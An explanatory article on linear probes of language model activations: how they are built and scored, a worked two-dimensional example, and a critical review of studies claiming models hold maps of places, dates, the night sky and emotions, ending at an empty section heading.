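# Probing language models for simple concepts: places, objects and personas, and what the results mean for safety

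## What is a probe, and how is one built for a simple concept?

A probe is a small statistical model that researchers fit to the internal numbers of a larger neural network to find out whether those numbers carry a particular piece of information. The larger network is often a language model, a program that continues a text by predicting what comes next. The information may be simple, such as whether a sentence names a city, how far north the city lies, or which character a user has asked the model to play. It may also bear on safety, such as whether the model's answer is a lie. Researchers train the probe on texts whose right answers they already know, then test it on new texts. If it performs well on these, the network contains the information in a form that a simple calculation can pick out.

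*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) dates the probing of language systems to about 2015. Probes are attractive partly because running one alongside the model adds very little computation. A typical probe has a few thousand adjustable numbers, while the model has billions.

### Tokens, layers and activations

Software first cuts a text into tokens, which are short words or fragments of longer ones. The model looks up each token in a fixed table to get a list of numbers, called the token's embedding. The list passes through a stack of layers, each of which changes it a little. Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers and uses lists of 4,096 numbers.

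Nearly all current language models are transformers, whose layers each have two parts. According to *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023), attention moves information between token positions, while a multilayer perceptron works on each token separately. Both parts read from a running total, called the residual stream, and add their output back into it, so information from an early layer can travel directly to any later one. Later papers credit this view of the residual stream to *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* by Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021).

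An activation is the list of numbers a model produces for one token after one layer. In Llama-3-8B, each activation is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a 4,096-dimensional space. A twenty-token sentence yields 660 activations, because each token has one from the embedding table and one from each of the 32 layers. Researchers can also take activations from inside a layer's components, but the residual stream "has become the standard probing site" (*Undercurrent*, 2026).

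In these models, a token's activation depends only on that token and the ones before it, which also limits where a probe is useful. In "She flew to Paris, Texas", the activation at "Paris" cannot reflect the word "Texas". Only the last position has access to the entire input. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) gives this as the reason to look there for any computation that depends on the whole text.

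### Concepts as directions

Most probes are linear. A linear probe multiplies each number in the activation h by a weight and adds up the results:

score = w · h = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + w₃h₃ + …

The probe's weights define a direction in activation space, called the concept direction, and its score measures how far an activation lies along it. The probe can work only if activations from texts with the concept lie further along some direction than activations from texts without it. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks arrange their activations this way.

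The best-known precursor to probing is word-vector arithmetic. *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations* (Mikolov, Yih and Zweig, 2013) examined the differences between word vectors learned by an early neural language model. The difference between "man" and "woman" was close to the difference between "king" and "queen", so "King − Man + Woman" was very near "Queen". The paper tested this pattern on 8,000 grammatical analogy questions, such as "see is to saw as return is to what?", by computing the vector where the answer should lie and choosing the nearest word. The best vectors gave the right word 39.6% of the time, while guessing would have been right a small fraction of one percent of the time.

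These were static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector whatever the sentence around it. The regularity was real, but its strength depended heavily on the test. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a later set of such embeddings, scored 75% on one collection of analogies and below 30% on a larger one.

The word "probe" in this sense, and the practice of fitting one at every layer, come from image recognition. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) attached a separate linear classifier to each layer of an image network and trained it to identify what the picture showed, without changing the network itself. They compared the probes to thermometers that measure the temperature at many places at once. In ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, the probe's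 error was 0.99 on the raw pixels, 0.94 at the first of sixteen measuring points inside the network, and 0.31 at the last, with almost no increases along the way.

A network's layers cannot add information about a picture, since everything there is to learn about a lion in a photograph is already in the pixels. The layers change the form of the information, and a linear probe's accuracy depends on that form. Alain and Bengio illustrated this with the raw bytes of an image file, which hold everything the picture does, but not in a form that a person could use to spot a lion in time to escape. Researchers prefer simple probes for the same reason. A sufficiently powerful classifier could learn to recognise lions from raw pixels, so its success would tell a researcher little about the network's layers.

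The hypothesis got its current name in machine learning from a 2022 paper by Elhage and others. Lee and colleagues counted 11 new papers using the name in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also argue that much of this literature leaves the claim too vague to test. In the strong version, every concept in a network corresponds to a direction, which is false, since models arrange days of the week in a circle. In the weak version, only some concepts do, so no counterexample can refute it. Lee and colleagues propose tying each claim to one model, one location in it, one concept and one body of test data. A concept then counts as linearly represented there if some linear probe predicts it with an error below a stated limit. Probing studies test this narrower claim, which an experiment can refute.

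People also mean different things by "represented". Park, Choe and Veitch (2023) distinguish three meanings in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*. The first is that word pairs differing only in the concept differ by parallel vectors, as in the king and queen example. The second is that a linear probe can measure the concept. The third is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output, which researchers call steering. Park and colleagues proved that these meanings coincide under a suitable definition of angle and length. But as Lee and colleagues point out, the proofs cover only the last layer, and most successful probes read from the middle of the network. So the theory supports probing less than its frequent citation suggests, and a good probe score doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe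 found.

### Building the probe

Suppose the aim is a probe that detects when a text mentions a place.

Building a probe starts with defining the concept, and the choice of definition can decide the result. Lee and colleagues retell the case of a small transformer trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white disc reached only 62–75% accuracy, which looked like evidence against a linear representation. When the researchers relabelled the same squares as "mine" or "yours", from the point of view of the player to move, accuracy rose to 99%, showing that a linear probe could read the board after all.

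The next step is to collect matched examples, with and without the concept, which should differ in as little else as possible. "They argued about Lisbon" and "They argued about ladders" make a reasonable pair, but Lisbon has a capital letter and ladders does not, and a probe will use the capital if that is the easiest way to get the labels right. Adding people's names and brands to the examples without places removes this shortcut, though others remain. Park and colleagues give a subtler example: if the French texts in a dataset were mostly about men, a probe for French would partly become a probe for men.

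The builder then chooses which activation represents the text. The usual options are the activation at the last token, the activation at the last token of the word in question, or the average over all tokens. In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) found that the last token separated their classes better than the maximum over tokens. How well the average works depends on the length of the text.

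Researchers usually fit a separate probe at each layer because they can't know in advance which will work best. *Stagewise and interpretable emergence of inside-outside computation in Transformer-based language models* (2026) does this with standardised activations, meaning that each number has first been rescaled to a common mean and spread. Middle layers tend to work best. In one 28-layer model that Lee and colleagues cite, the fifteenth layer was best for a range of concepts. They consider the reason an open problem.

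Finally, the builder tests the probe on examples that weren't used to fit it. With 4,096 dimensions and only a few hundred examples, some direction will almost always separate the two classes perfectly, even if the labels are random, so success on the training data doesn't show that the probe has found the concept. Builders commonly use most of the data for fitting, a small validation set for choosing the layer and other settings, and a test set for the final score, which is the concept's decodability.

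### Four formulas and two scores

The label y is 1 for texts with the concept and 0 for texts without it. The average activations of the two groups are μ₁ and μ₀.

**Difference of means.** The simplest concept direction joins the two averages:

w = μ₁ − μ₀

It requires no optimisation and works with few examples, but it ignores how the activations scatter around their averages.

**Logistic regression.** This turns the score into a probability,

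p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)),

and chooses w and b to minimise the following sum over the training examples:

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

The first part of the loss penalises confident wrong answers. The second part keeps the weights small, and the constant λ sets how strongly it does so. The loss has a single minimum, so training cannot get stuck elsewhere. Without the second part, the weights grow forever whenever the classes are perfectly separable, and their direction drifts towards the one with the widest gap between the classes. *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts* (2024) uses the same sigmoid form to test residual-stream activations.

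**Ridge regression.** For a numerical target such as latitude, the probe predicts ŷ = w · h + b and minimises the squared error plus the same penalty:

Σ (y − ŷ)² + λ‖w‖²

Once the data have mean zero, the solution is w = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X holds one activation per row, y is the list of targets and I is the identity matrix.

**Regularised discriminant.** This corrects the difference of means for the scatter within each class:

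w = (S + λI)⁻¹(μ₁ − μ₀)

S is the within-class covariance, which records how examples of the same class vary around their own average and which numbers vary together. With n training examples,

S = 1/(n − 2) × Σ (h − μ)(h − μ)ᵀ,

where μ is the average of the class to which h belongs. Multiplying by the inverse turns the direction away from those along which members of one class already differ a lot. With fewer examples than dimensions S has no inverse, and adding λI cures that. Sadeghi and Becker treat the formula as a dial. A very large λ gives back the difference of means, and a small one applies the full correction. If a ridge regression uses the 0 and 1 labels as its targets, it finds the same direction, with λ on a different scale.

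For a yes-or-no concept, the usual score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the probe scores a random example with the concept above a random example without it, with ties counting half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Unlike accuracy, the AUROC does not depend on where the builder sets the threshold between yes and no, so a probe with an excellent AUROC can still raise many false alarms if the threshold is set badly.

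For numerical targets the score is R², the share of variation in the target that the probe accounts for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²,

where ȳ is the average of the targets. Take three cities at latitudes 10, 30 and 50 and a probe that predicts 20, 30 and 40. The squared errors add up to 200 and the squared distances from the average to 800, so R² is 0.75. Always guessing the average gives 0, and on new data a bad probe can fall below that.

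### A worked example

Real activations have thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show why the formulas give different results. In this example, three texts about places have the activations (3, 1), (4, 2) and (5, 3), and three texts about objects have (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3). Within each class, the two numbers rise together, perhaps because both increase with text length.

The place average is (4, 2) and the object average is (2, 2), so the difference of means is (2, 0). The second number has the same average in both classes, so it doesn't affect the score. The places then score 6, 8 and 10 and the objects 2, 4 and 6. The place scores higher in eight of the nine place-object pairs and ties in the other, which gives an AUROC of 8.5/9, or about 0.94.

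The direction (1, −1) works better because it subtracts the second number from the first, which cancels whatever raises both. Every place then scores 2 and every object scores 0. The second number alone doesn't distinguish places from objects, but the probe needs it to correct the first.

The discriminant finds this without help. In each class the deviations from the average are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1), so every entry of S equals 1. S has no inverse, but S + λI has one for any positive λ, and applying it to (2, 0) gives

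2 / (λ(λ + 2)) × (1 + λ, −1).

Only the direction matters, and it is (1 + λ, −1). This direction moves towards (1, −1) as λ shrinks to zero, and towards the difference of means as λ grows.

| Activation | Class | Score along (2, 0) | Score along (2, −1), λ = 1 | Score along (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | place | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| (4, 2) | place | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| (5, 3) | place | 10 | 7 | 2 |
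| (1, 1) | object | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| (2, 2) | object | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| (3, 3) | object | 6 | 3 | 0 |
| AUROC | | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |

Any finite λ separates these six points. The lowest-scoring place always scores 2 more than the highest-scoring object, while the spread within each class is 2λ. At λ = 100, the places score from 302 to 502 and the objects from 100 to 300, so even slight noise would make the gap useless.

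Something similar happens in real models. Sadeghi and Becker varied λ across its range in three models of 8 to 12 billion parameters, with probes for whether an answer was true and whether a review was positive. At the difference-of-means end, the AUROC on new examples was between 0.60 and 0.89. It peaked at 0.96–0.98 when λ was close to the average within-class variance per dimension, which is exactly 1 in the toy example. Reducing λ further did not help, presumably because the correction then relies too heavily on a covariance estimated from limited data. These results apply only to detection, because in all six combinations of model and concept, the direction that detected the concept best was not the one that steered it best.

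### A complete modern case

In *What are They Thinking?*, Abdelwahab, Collins and colleagues (2026) at the University of Toronto carried out the whole procedure for four concepts: ambition, investigation, democracy and envy. These concepts are more abstract than places or objects. Most of the effort went into preparing the examples.

The team began with 30,000 templates of one to three sentences from old books in Project Gutenberg, a free online library. For each template, OpenAI's GPT-4o wrote one new text with the concept and one without it, both meant to keep the original's grammatical structure. For ambition, one template was a line in which a Miss Anstice wants "the girls to understand this". The version with ambition was "I aim to reach a million followers this year", and in the version without it, Sarah needs her followers to see something. The prompts rotated through settings such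 as sport, politics and music. The researchers then removed pairs that named the concept or a close synonym, and used a second GPT-4o prompt to relabel everything. Its labels matched human labels on 92% to 98% of a hand-checked sample, depending on the concept. The final datasets had between 8,296 and 15,350 examples, split into 70% for training, 10% for validation and 20% for testing.

They fitted probes at every layer of seven open models, five probes per layer with different random starts, and averaged the results. In Llama-3-8B, the last token gave these accuracies on the test set:

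| Concept | Layer 1 | Layer 15 | Layer 32 | Layer 15, 80 weights | Layer 32, 80 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ambition | 81% | 91% | 92% | 80% | 88% |
| Investigation | 83% | 90% | 92% | 79% | 87% |
| Democracy | 79% | 96% | 95% | 80% | 92% |
| Envy | 84% | 95% | 94% | 87% | 87% |

Before the first layer, the last token's embedding gave close to 50%, as expected, since the final token of a sentence alone carries almost no information about ambition. The right-hand columns come from much smaller probes. The team compressed each activation to its 80 main directions of variation, computed from the templates, and fitted only 80 weights. Abdelwahab and colleagues present this as good accuracy from a tiny probe, which is fair for the last layer, but at layer 15 the smaller probes were 8 to 16 percentage points less accurate. They are also not as small as they sound, because the compression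 step has numbers of its own, and combining it with the 80 weights gives a single list of 4,096 weights again. The restriction's real effect is to limit how freely the probe can fit the labels. With shuffled labels, accuracy fell to about 50%.

A probe for ambition reached 87% when the team gave it only the average of the embeddings of all the tokens in an example, taken before the model had done any processing. Averaging keeps a text's vocabulary but loses its word order, so most of the label was available from the choice of words, despite the templates and the filter for telltale terms. The fifteen layers of computation behind the 91% result added four points.

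Longer texts give better evidence of what the model contributes. For each concept, the team had a language model write 50 stories of 32 sentences, with the concept absent everywhere except in the two sentences that link the paragraphs. They ran the ambition probe from layer 13 after every word. Averaged over the stories, its output rose above 0.5 in the linking sentences and fell back below 0.5 in the paragraphs that followed. The pattern disappeared with a running average over all tokens so far, because the few words about ambition were averaged with hundreds of others. Word counts explain this rise and fall less easily than they explain the 87%, but a probe that responded mainly to the most recent words might produce much the same curve.

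The curves call for some caution because the researchers used the same 50 stories to pick the layer that tracked each concept best. In Llama-3-8B, the best layers ranged from layer 7 for democracy to layer 31 for investigation. A language model also wrote all the examples on request, so the training and test sets share its writing patterns. Abdelwahab and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on truly different text could be lower.

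### Why start with simple concepts

Less clear-cut concepts are harder to label, as the Toronto labels show. Four people marked several hundred examples for ambition and for envy, and their agreement was 0.75 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The team dropped the disputed examples, 37 of 397 for ambition and 29 of 500 for envy, and used the rest to check the automatic labeller. When a probe for envy gets an example wrong, the error may come from the probe, the model's activations or the label, and there is no independent way to tell which.

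Sharkey and colleagues note that probing works only for concepts that researchers can define precisely enough to build good data. Geography is about as suitable as any subject, because anyone can look up the latitude of Lisbon and find thousands of equally good labels in an atlas. Deception is poorly suited to probing, since the same false sentence may be a lie or an honest mistake.

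## Do models hold a map of places that a probe can read?

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a map of places from a language model. They gave the model place names and fitted probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the resulting activations. They were responding to a dispute about whether language models learn only correlations between words or something closer to a model of the world that the words describe. Some later studies extend their work, and others dispute it.

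Three of the six datasets contain places, and three contain things with dates. The world dataset has 39,585 cities, lakes, buildings and other places, each with an English Wikipedia article that drew at least 5,000 views in three years. The historical dataset has 37,539 people who died between 1000 BC and 2000 AD, drawn from the 350 most famous of each decade. The other four cover places in the United States; places in New York City; songs, films and books since 1950; and New York Times headlines from 2010 to 2020.

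About a quarter of the world names originally ended in a state or province, as in "Dallas County, Iowa". A probe on the last token would have just read "Iowa", so the researchers rewrote such names in the form "Iowa's Dallas County". The probed token is then no longer part of the state or province name, but attention can still carry that information to it from earlier in the name.

They ran every name through the three sizes of Llama-2, Meta's open model at the time, and six smaller models from the Pythia research family. For each layer, they took the residual-stream activation at the last token of the name and fitted a ridge regression. The table gives R² on unseen names for the Llama-2 models with 7 billion (7B) and 70 billion (70B) parameters, at a layer 60% of the way through each model.

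| Dataset | Names | 7B, linear probe | 70B, linear probe | 70B, nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 | 0.926 |
| US places | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 | 0.869 |
| New York City places | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 | 0.312 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 | 0.839 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 | 0.884 |
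| Headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 | 0.739 |

The nonlinear probe was a small network with 256 hidden units. On the 70B model it never beat the linear probe by more than 0.015, and on New York it did worse. A weighted sum of the model's activations is therefore enough to predict these places and dates about as well as the network does. New York was the hardest dataset, probably because few people write about individual bus depots and housing blocks. The largest model also had its biggest relative lead there.

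Probe accuracy rose smoothly through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Larger models did better throughout. The Llama models did far better than the Pythia models. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect this is because Llama-2 was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion.

Asking the 70B model for the latitude and longitude before giving the name barely changed the probe's score. Putting ten random tokens before the name lowered the score surprisingly far, and writing the name in capitals lowered it somewhat less. The probe dated headlines more accurately from a full stop placed after them than from their last word, which suggests the model gathers information about a sentence at its closing punctuation.

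### A map or a list of countries

Gurnee and Tegmark themselves raise the most serious objection to reading these scores as a map. Suppose that each country c has its own direction v_c in the activations, and that a place's activation h scores 1 along the direction of its own country and 0 along all the others. A probe can then use

w = Σ latitude(c) × v_c,

and w · h will equal the latitude of the country's centre for every place in that country. With weights of about 39 for Portugal, 0 for Kenya and −36 for Chile, the probe would put Lisbon and Porto at the same latitude and still score very well, because most countries are small compared with the world. The model would hold only a list of countries. The geography would come from the labels that the researchers used to fit the probe.

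To test this, they left out one country at a time, fitted the probe on the rest and applied it to the missing country. They measured proximity error, the share of other places whose predicted positions are closer to a place's true location than its own predicted position is. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the 70B model, the error rose from 0.071 when the probe's training data included the country to 0.164 when it did not. Leaving out a US state raised the error from 0.121 to 0.188, and leaving out a New York borough raised it from 0.262 to 0.433, which is not far from guessing. Leaving out a century of historical figures raised it only slightly, from 0.115 to 0.119.

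The probe put countries missing from its training data in roughly the right direction from the centre of the map, though at the wrong distance. If the country directions were unrelated to one another, the probe would have no weight for a missing country and would place it near the average of all the others. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model represents position and that the probe memorises the conversion into degrees. They also concede that it doesn't rule out the objection, because the model could have features for groups of countries. For example, a probe trained without Portugal could still use a "southern Europe" feature to place it.

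The probe might also rely on separate directions for different types of place, such as cities and lakes. Leaving a whole type of place out of the probe's training data raised the 70B model's error only from 0.113 to 0.147, so the types appear to share most of their directions. The probe generalised less well for works of art, where leaving out a type, such as books, raised the error from 0.159 to 0.271.

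The two researchers guess that the underlying structure is a mesh of reference points at several scales, with each place a blend of the points nearest to it. If they are right, the two readings are more similar than they seem, because a list of countries, provinces and towns in which neighbouring places have neighbouring activations is effectively a map. The remaining disagreement is about how much spatial order the entries have, and whether it exceeds what ordinary word statistics would produce.

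### Space neurons and time neurons

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for evidence that the model uses this information. A neuron is a single unit in a multilayer perceptron, with one set of weights for reading from the residual stream and another for writing back to it. They searched for neurons whose weights pointed in nearly the same direction as a probe, and found several that tracked location or date across all the types of name in a dataset. The labels helped identify these neurons, but the neurons' weights came from ordinary training on text.

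One neuron in layer 19 of Llama-2-7B has a correlation of 0.77 with the release dates of songs, films and books. Researchers wrote prompts stating that a named work "was written in 19", which left the model to supply the decade, and fixed the neuron at a series of values throughout the prompt. They tested one song, one film and one book, and in each case changing this neuron could change the predicted decade.

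In a second experiment, they set a neuron to zero and listed the ten Wikipedia passages where the model's predictions worsened most. For one space neuron, all ten passages were about climate, and in most of them the model had to predict a letter code from the Köppen climate classification. For another, the word to predict was "Europe" in five of the ten passages, including one that described Mount Etna as one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. Setting one of the time neurons to zero mainly worsened predictions in passages about pop singles from the early 1990s.

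The time experiment is the more direct of the two because the output it changed was a date, but it used only three works. The lists of damaged passages show what the neurons are relevant to but not how much the model depends on them. Climate zones and continents are also facts about whole regions, so a list of regions would explain these results about as well as a map.

### The same test without a language model

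Researchers had found geography in word statistics long before this. In *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, Louwerse and Zwaan (2009) compared the contexts in which newspapers mentioned 50 large American cities and recovered a rough layout of the country, which correlated with the real one at 0.28 to 0.53. In *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021) probed 3,527 cities and found that Word2Vec, a set of static word embeddings, did about as well as the language models of the time. Average errors ranged from 2,500 to 5,000 km. Gurnee and Tegmark attributed these poor results to the small size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters, but they did not test static embeddings on their own, much larger datasets.

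Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, used the same places and historical figures, the same split into training and test data and the same kind of probe, but replaced the model's activations with static embeddings. Barenholtz represented each name as the average of its words' vectors, which record only which words tend to occur near which others.

Word vectors accounted for half or more of the variation in location, with R² averaged over latitude and longitude of 0.50 for GloVe, 0.56 for Word2Vec and 0.59 for fastText. For year of death, R² was between 0.42 and 0.57. Llama-2-7B's embedding of the last token, before any layer had processed it, did about as well on location (0.49 for latitude and 0.56 for longitude). Gurnee and Tegmark started from layer 1, so their curves do not show how much of this information the embeddings already contained.

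Barenholtz checked which common words had vectors more similar to those of place names further east, west, north or south. Eastern places were closer to British spellings such as "learnt" and "organising", and western ones to American universities such as UCLA and Purdue. Southern places were closer to "Mozambican", "Australians" and "dengue". Similarity to a single word correlated with position by 0.45 at most, but a probe can combine many words, which may be how it recovers coordinates. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) gives a mathematical account of why coordinates become readable when the chance of two place names appearing together depends on the distance between them.

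Averaging gives a single vector to everything that shares a name, so the vector for "Paris" mixes the French capital with the town in Texas and everyone called Paris. To avoid this, Barenholtz also tested Wikipedia2Vec, which gives each Wikipedia article its own fixed vector, trained to predict the words around links to that article and the articles it links with. The next table compares everything on the 5,984 test places that have such a vector. The within-country column shows the correlation between predicted and true position after subtracting each country's average from both.

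| Representation | R², latitude / longitude | Within-country correlation | Median error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe, average of the name's words | 0.48 / 0.55 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 3,480 km |
| fastText, average of the name's words | 0.59 / 0.62 | 0.12 / 0.08 | 3,038 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, average of the name's words | 0.61 / 0.66 | 0.13 / 0.09 | 2,879 km |
| Wikipedia2Vec, vector of the article | 0.79 / 0.79 | 0.25 / 0.11 | 2,448 km |
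| Pythia-2.8B | 0.77 / 0.81 | 0.21 / 0.13 | 1,192 km |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.89 / 0.90 | 0.36 / 0.24 | 758 km |

The article vectors match Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, on R², but their median error is twice as large. R² depends on squared errors, so a few places predicted on the wrong continent can outweigh thousands of good predictions. Pythia presumably locates the typical place much more accurately but makes more very large mistakes. A comparison by R² alone misses this difference, which would matter to anyone using the map.

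Static vectors came even closer to matching Llama-2-7B on year of death. The article vectors scored 0.80 and Llama-2-7B scored 0.82, with median errors of 109 and 84 years respectively.

### Inside countries and across continents

Knowing only which country each place is in, and guessing that country's average position, would give an R² of 0.96 for latitude and 0.97 for longitude. Both are higher than the R² of any probe in either study. An R² of 0.91 is therefore no evidence that a model knows where places are within a country. The same goes for dates, where knowing only the century gives an R² of 1.00 to two decimal places.

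Every representation ordered places poorly within countries, though Llama-2-7B did best. When Barenholtz replaced each of the Llama probe's predictions with the average prediction for the place's country, R² rose from 0.88 to 0.93 for latitude and 0.94 for longitude, so the variation in the probe's predictions within a country was mostly noise. No representation ordered historical figures within a century with a correlation above 0.14.

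A further experiment in the same paper suggests that the language models' activations also encode where places lie within a country. Barenholtz subtracted from each activation everything that a linear map could predict from the place's country. R² then dropped to about zero, as the list-of-countries reading implies. But a new probe, fitted to what remained, ordered places within countries much better than the original had. The correlation rose from 0.35 to 0.55 for latitude and from 0.23 to 0.53 for longitude. The original probe's weights probably mostly separated countries, because that gave almost all the possible reduction in error, and so missed finer distinctions in the activations. When Barenholtz also subtracted what the static vectors could predict, the correlations fell only to 0.46 for latitude and 0.39 for longitude.

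So Llama-2-7B encodes some geography within countries, and a linear copy of the static vectors doesn't account for most of it. But the model may still hold a list of which state or province each place is in, rather than a map. The correlation pools all countries, which gives the most weight to large ones such as the United States and Russia, where knowing the state or province would help a lot in predicting a place's location. Some of the names include the state, such as that of Dallas County, Iowa.

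The probes failed when whole continents were left out of their training data. Barenholtz fitted each probe on four continents and tested it on the fifth. Over all five tests, Llama-2-7B's R² was −0.22 for latitude and −0.64 for longitude, and the article vectors scored −0.03 and −0.68. All four scores are worse than always guessing the average. When the Americas were left out, Llama's median error in longitude was 152°, nearly the other side of the world. This fits with Gurnee and Tegmark's milder result for single countries, where the neighbouring countries stayed in the training data and could help the probe place the missing one.

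Probes for dates are also better at filling a gap than at going beyond the edge of their training data. When about two centuries were left out of the middle of the timeline, Llama's median error for people who died in the gap was between 97 and 133 years, close to its usual 101. When everyone who died before 1151 was left out, the median error for those people was 509 years. GloVe also handled the middle gaps about as well as usual, so filling a gap does not require a language model.

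Gurnee and Tegmark can still claim that location can be read linearly from a model's activations, much more precisely than from static vectors, and that at least one neuron aligned with a date probe affects the dates the model writes. But the high R² no longer supports their conclusion that the language model has a model of the world, because static vectors alone give most of that R². Barenholtz argues only that accurate decoding on unseen names fails to show that language models have an internal map, which leaves open whether they have one.

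Barenholtz's comparison has weak points too. Each article vector is already matched to the correct place, whereas a language model has to work out which place a name refers to. The vectors also come from Wikipedia, the source of the place data. The largest model in the comparison was Llama-2-7B, but the strongest original results came from a model ten times that size. The comparison also doesn't bear on the neuron experiments, because static vectors produce no output to change.

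### Globes, longitude and the night sky

Latitude and longitude are awkward targets for a linear probe, since Alaska and eastern Siberia are neighbours but lie at opposite ends of the longitude scale. On a globe of radius 1, a place with latitude φ and longitude λ has the coordinates

x = cos φ cos λ, y = cos φ sin λ, z = sin φ.

No weighted sum of x, y and z gives the correct longitude everywhere on the globe. If a model's activations represented places as points on a globe, a longitude probe fitted on Europe, Africa and Asia might work tolerably there and be badly wrong on the Americas. That could explain part of the failure on continents left out of the fitting, but not the failure for latitude, which depends on z alone.

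The blog post *There is a globe in your LLM* reports an attempt to predict x, y and z directly, using Gurnee and Tegmark's places and a version of Llama-3-8B. The average error was 535 miles in a straight line through the Earth, about the distance from Paris to Berlin. The test left out roughly 7,000 of the 40,000 places because the model could not name their country, so the model knew the country of every remaining place. The result also does not favour a globe over a flat map, because a list of countries can supply x, y and z just as it can supply latitude.

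A method that needs almost no labels avoids part of this problem. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) worked with commercial embedding models, which return a single vector for a whole text. They chose two pairs of places at opposite extremes, added up the differences between their vectors and ranked other places by how closely their vectors matched the resulting direction. A Google model's scores correlated at 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. Four labelled places cannot teach a probe the position of every country, so the arrangement must come largely from the embeddings. However, the places were famous and spread over the whole world, so getting the continents in the right order would be enough to produce a high correlation. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because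 it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

The same team looked for signs that longitude forms a loop. They split a set of well-known cities into three arcs and built a separate direction for each. One arc ran east from Tokyo across the Pacific to Manhattan. They measured the ordering with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs in the right order minus the share in the wrong order. The Pacific arc scored 0.85, higher than the arcs from Manhattan to Budapest (0.79) and from Budapest to Tokyo (0.45). On a single straight longitude axis, the Asian and American halves of the Pacific arc would each run backwards, and τ would be close to zero if the halves were equal in size. The result is therefore evidence against a single straight axis. It is weaker evidence that the model represents position itself, because the team embedded each city with its country, as in "Manhattan,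 United States", and putting the countries around the Pacific in order would be enough for a good score. Feuerstein and colleagues say only that the model may be capturing a circular longitude.

The sky is a cleaner example of a curved map. Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026), in *Sky sphere representation in language models*, put the names of 188 stars, constellations and other objects into 25 prompts such as "the closest constellation to X is". They took activations at the end of each prompt, reduced them to their main directions of variation and fitted a linear regression to positions on a sphere, leaving out one object at a time. In six of seven open models, R² reached 0.65 to 0.85 at the best layers, with median errors as low as 12° to 21°. A flat chart of the sky has an edge where one coordinate jumps from its highest value to its lowest, and the activations showed no sign of that coordinate.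 Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, reproduced the spherical pattern from word counts in four astronomy books.

The objection about countries also applies to stars. A typical constellation has a radius of 10° to 15°, so a probe that could identify only a star's constellation would have errors about as large as those Berdnikov and Liokumovich found. Leaving Betelgeuse out of the probe's training data is also a mild test if the rest of Orion stays in.

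The sky map depended heavily on the question, and it almost vanished from the main directions of variation when the prompts were about an object's age, brightness or discovery. Gurnee and Tegmark's results hardly changed when they asked for the location, but they took activations at the name, where the activation has to be useful for any question that might follow. At the end of a prompt, the model is about to answer one specific question, and the activation there reflects that question.

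A model can know where things are even when its activations hold a poor map. A probe could read very little from OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the exception among the seven models, but when asked outright for coordinates, the model placed over 70% of the objects within 1° of their true position. Maps can also come from answers alone. The blog post *how does a blind model see the earth* asked dozens of models whether each point on a grid of latitudes and longitudes was land or water. Small models produced smooth blobs, and many of the largest produced recognisable continents.

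### Pain and emotion

Barenholtz ran the same comparison on two recent claims about inner states. Tagliabue, Dung and Berg had reported a direction in 25 open models that separates descriptions of pain from matched descriptions of fear, sadness and neutral events. Averaged static vectors separated the same sentences with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.88, compared with 0.91 to 1.00 for the models. The static vectors were much worse at separating pain from intense pleasant experiences (0.66 to 0.71), while the direction separated them in every language model.

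The other claim came from Sofroniew and colleagues, who found directions for emotions in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. To make sure that these represented emotions rather than words, they used stories whose writer was forbidden to name the emotion or use a synonym. A story about grief could still contain related words, such as "funeral". The original stories were not public, so Barenholtz used 709 stories about twelve emotions that someone else had generated with the same instructions. Static vectors picked the right emotion for 41% to 51% of the test stories, compared with 8% for random guessing.

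Both original studies also steered the models and changed their behaviour, and static embeddings cannot reproduce or explain those changes. For claims based on decoding, Barenholtz proposes that researchers publish the static-embedding score on the same examples alongside the probe's score, and say whether the model's advantage is a finer version of the same sorting or something different in kind. The check takes little compute and does not require access to the model.

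## How are objects and everyday categories arranged?

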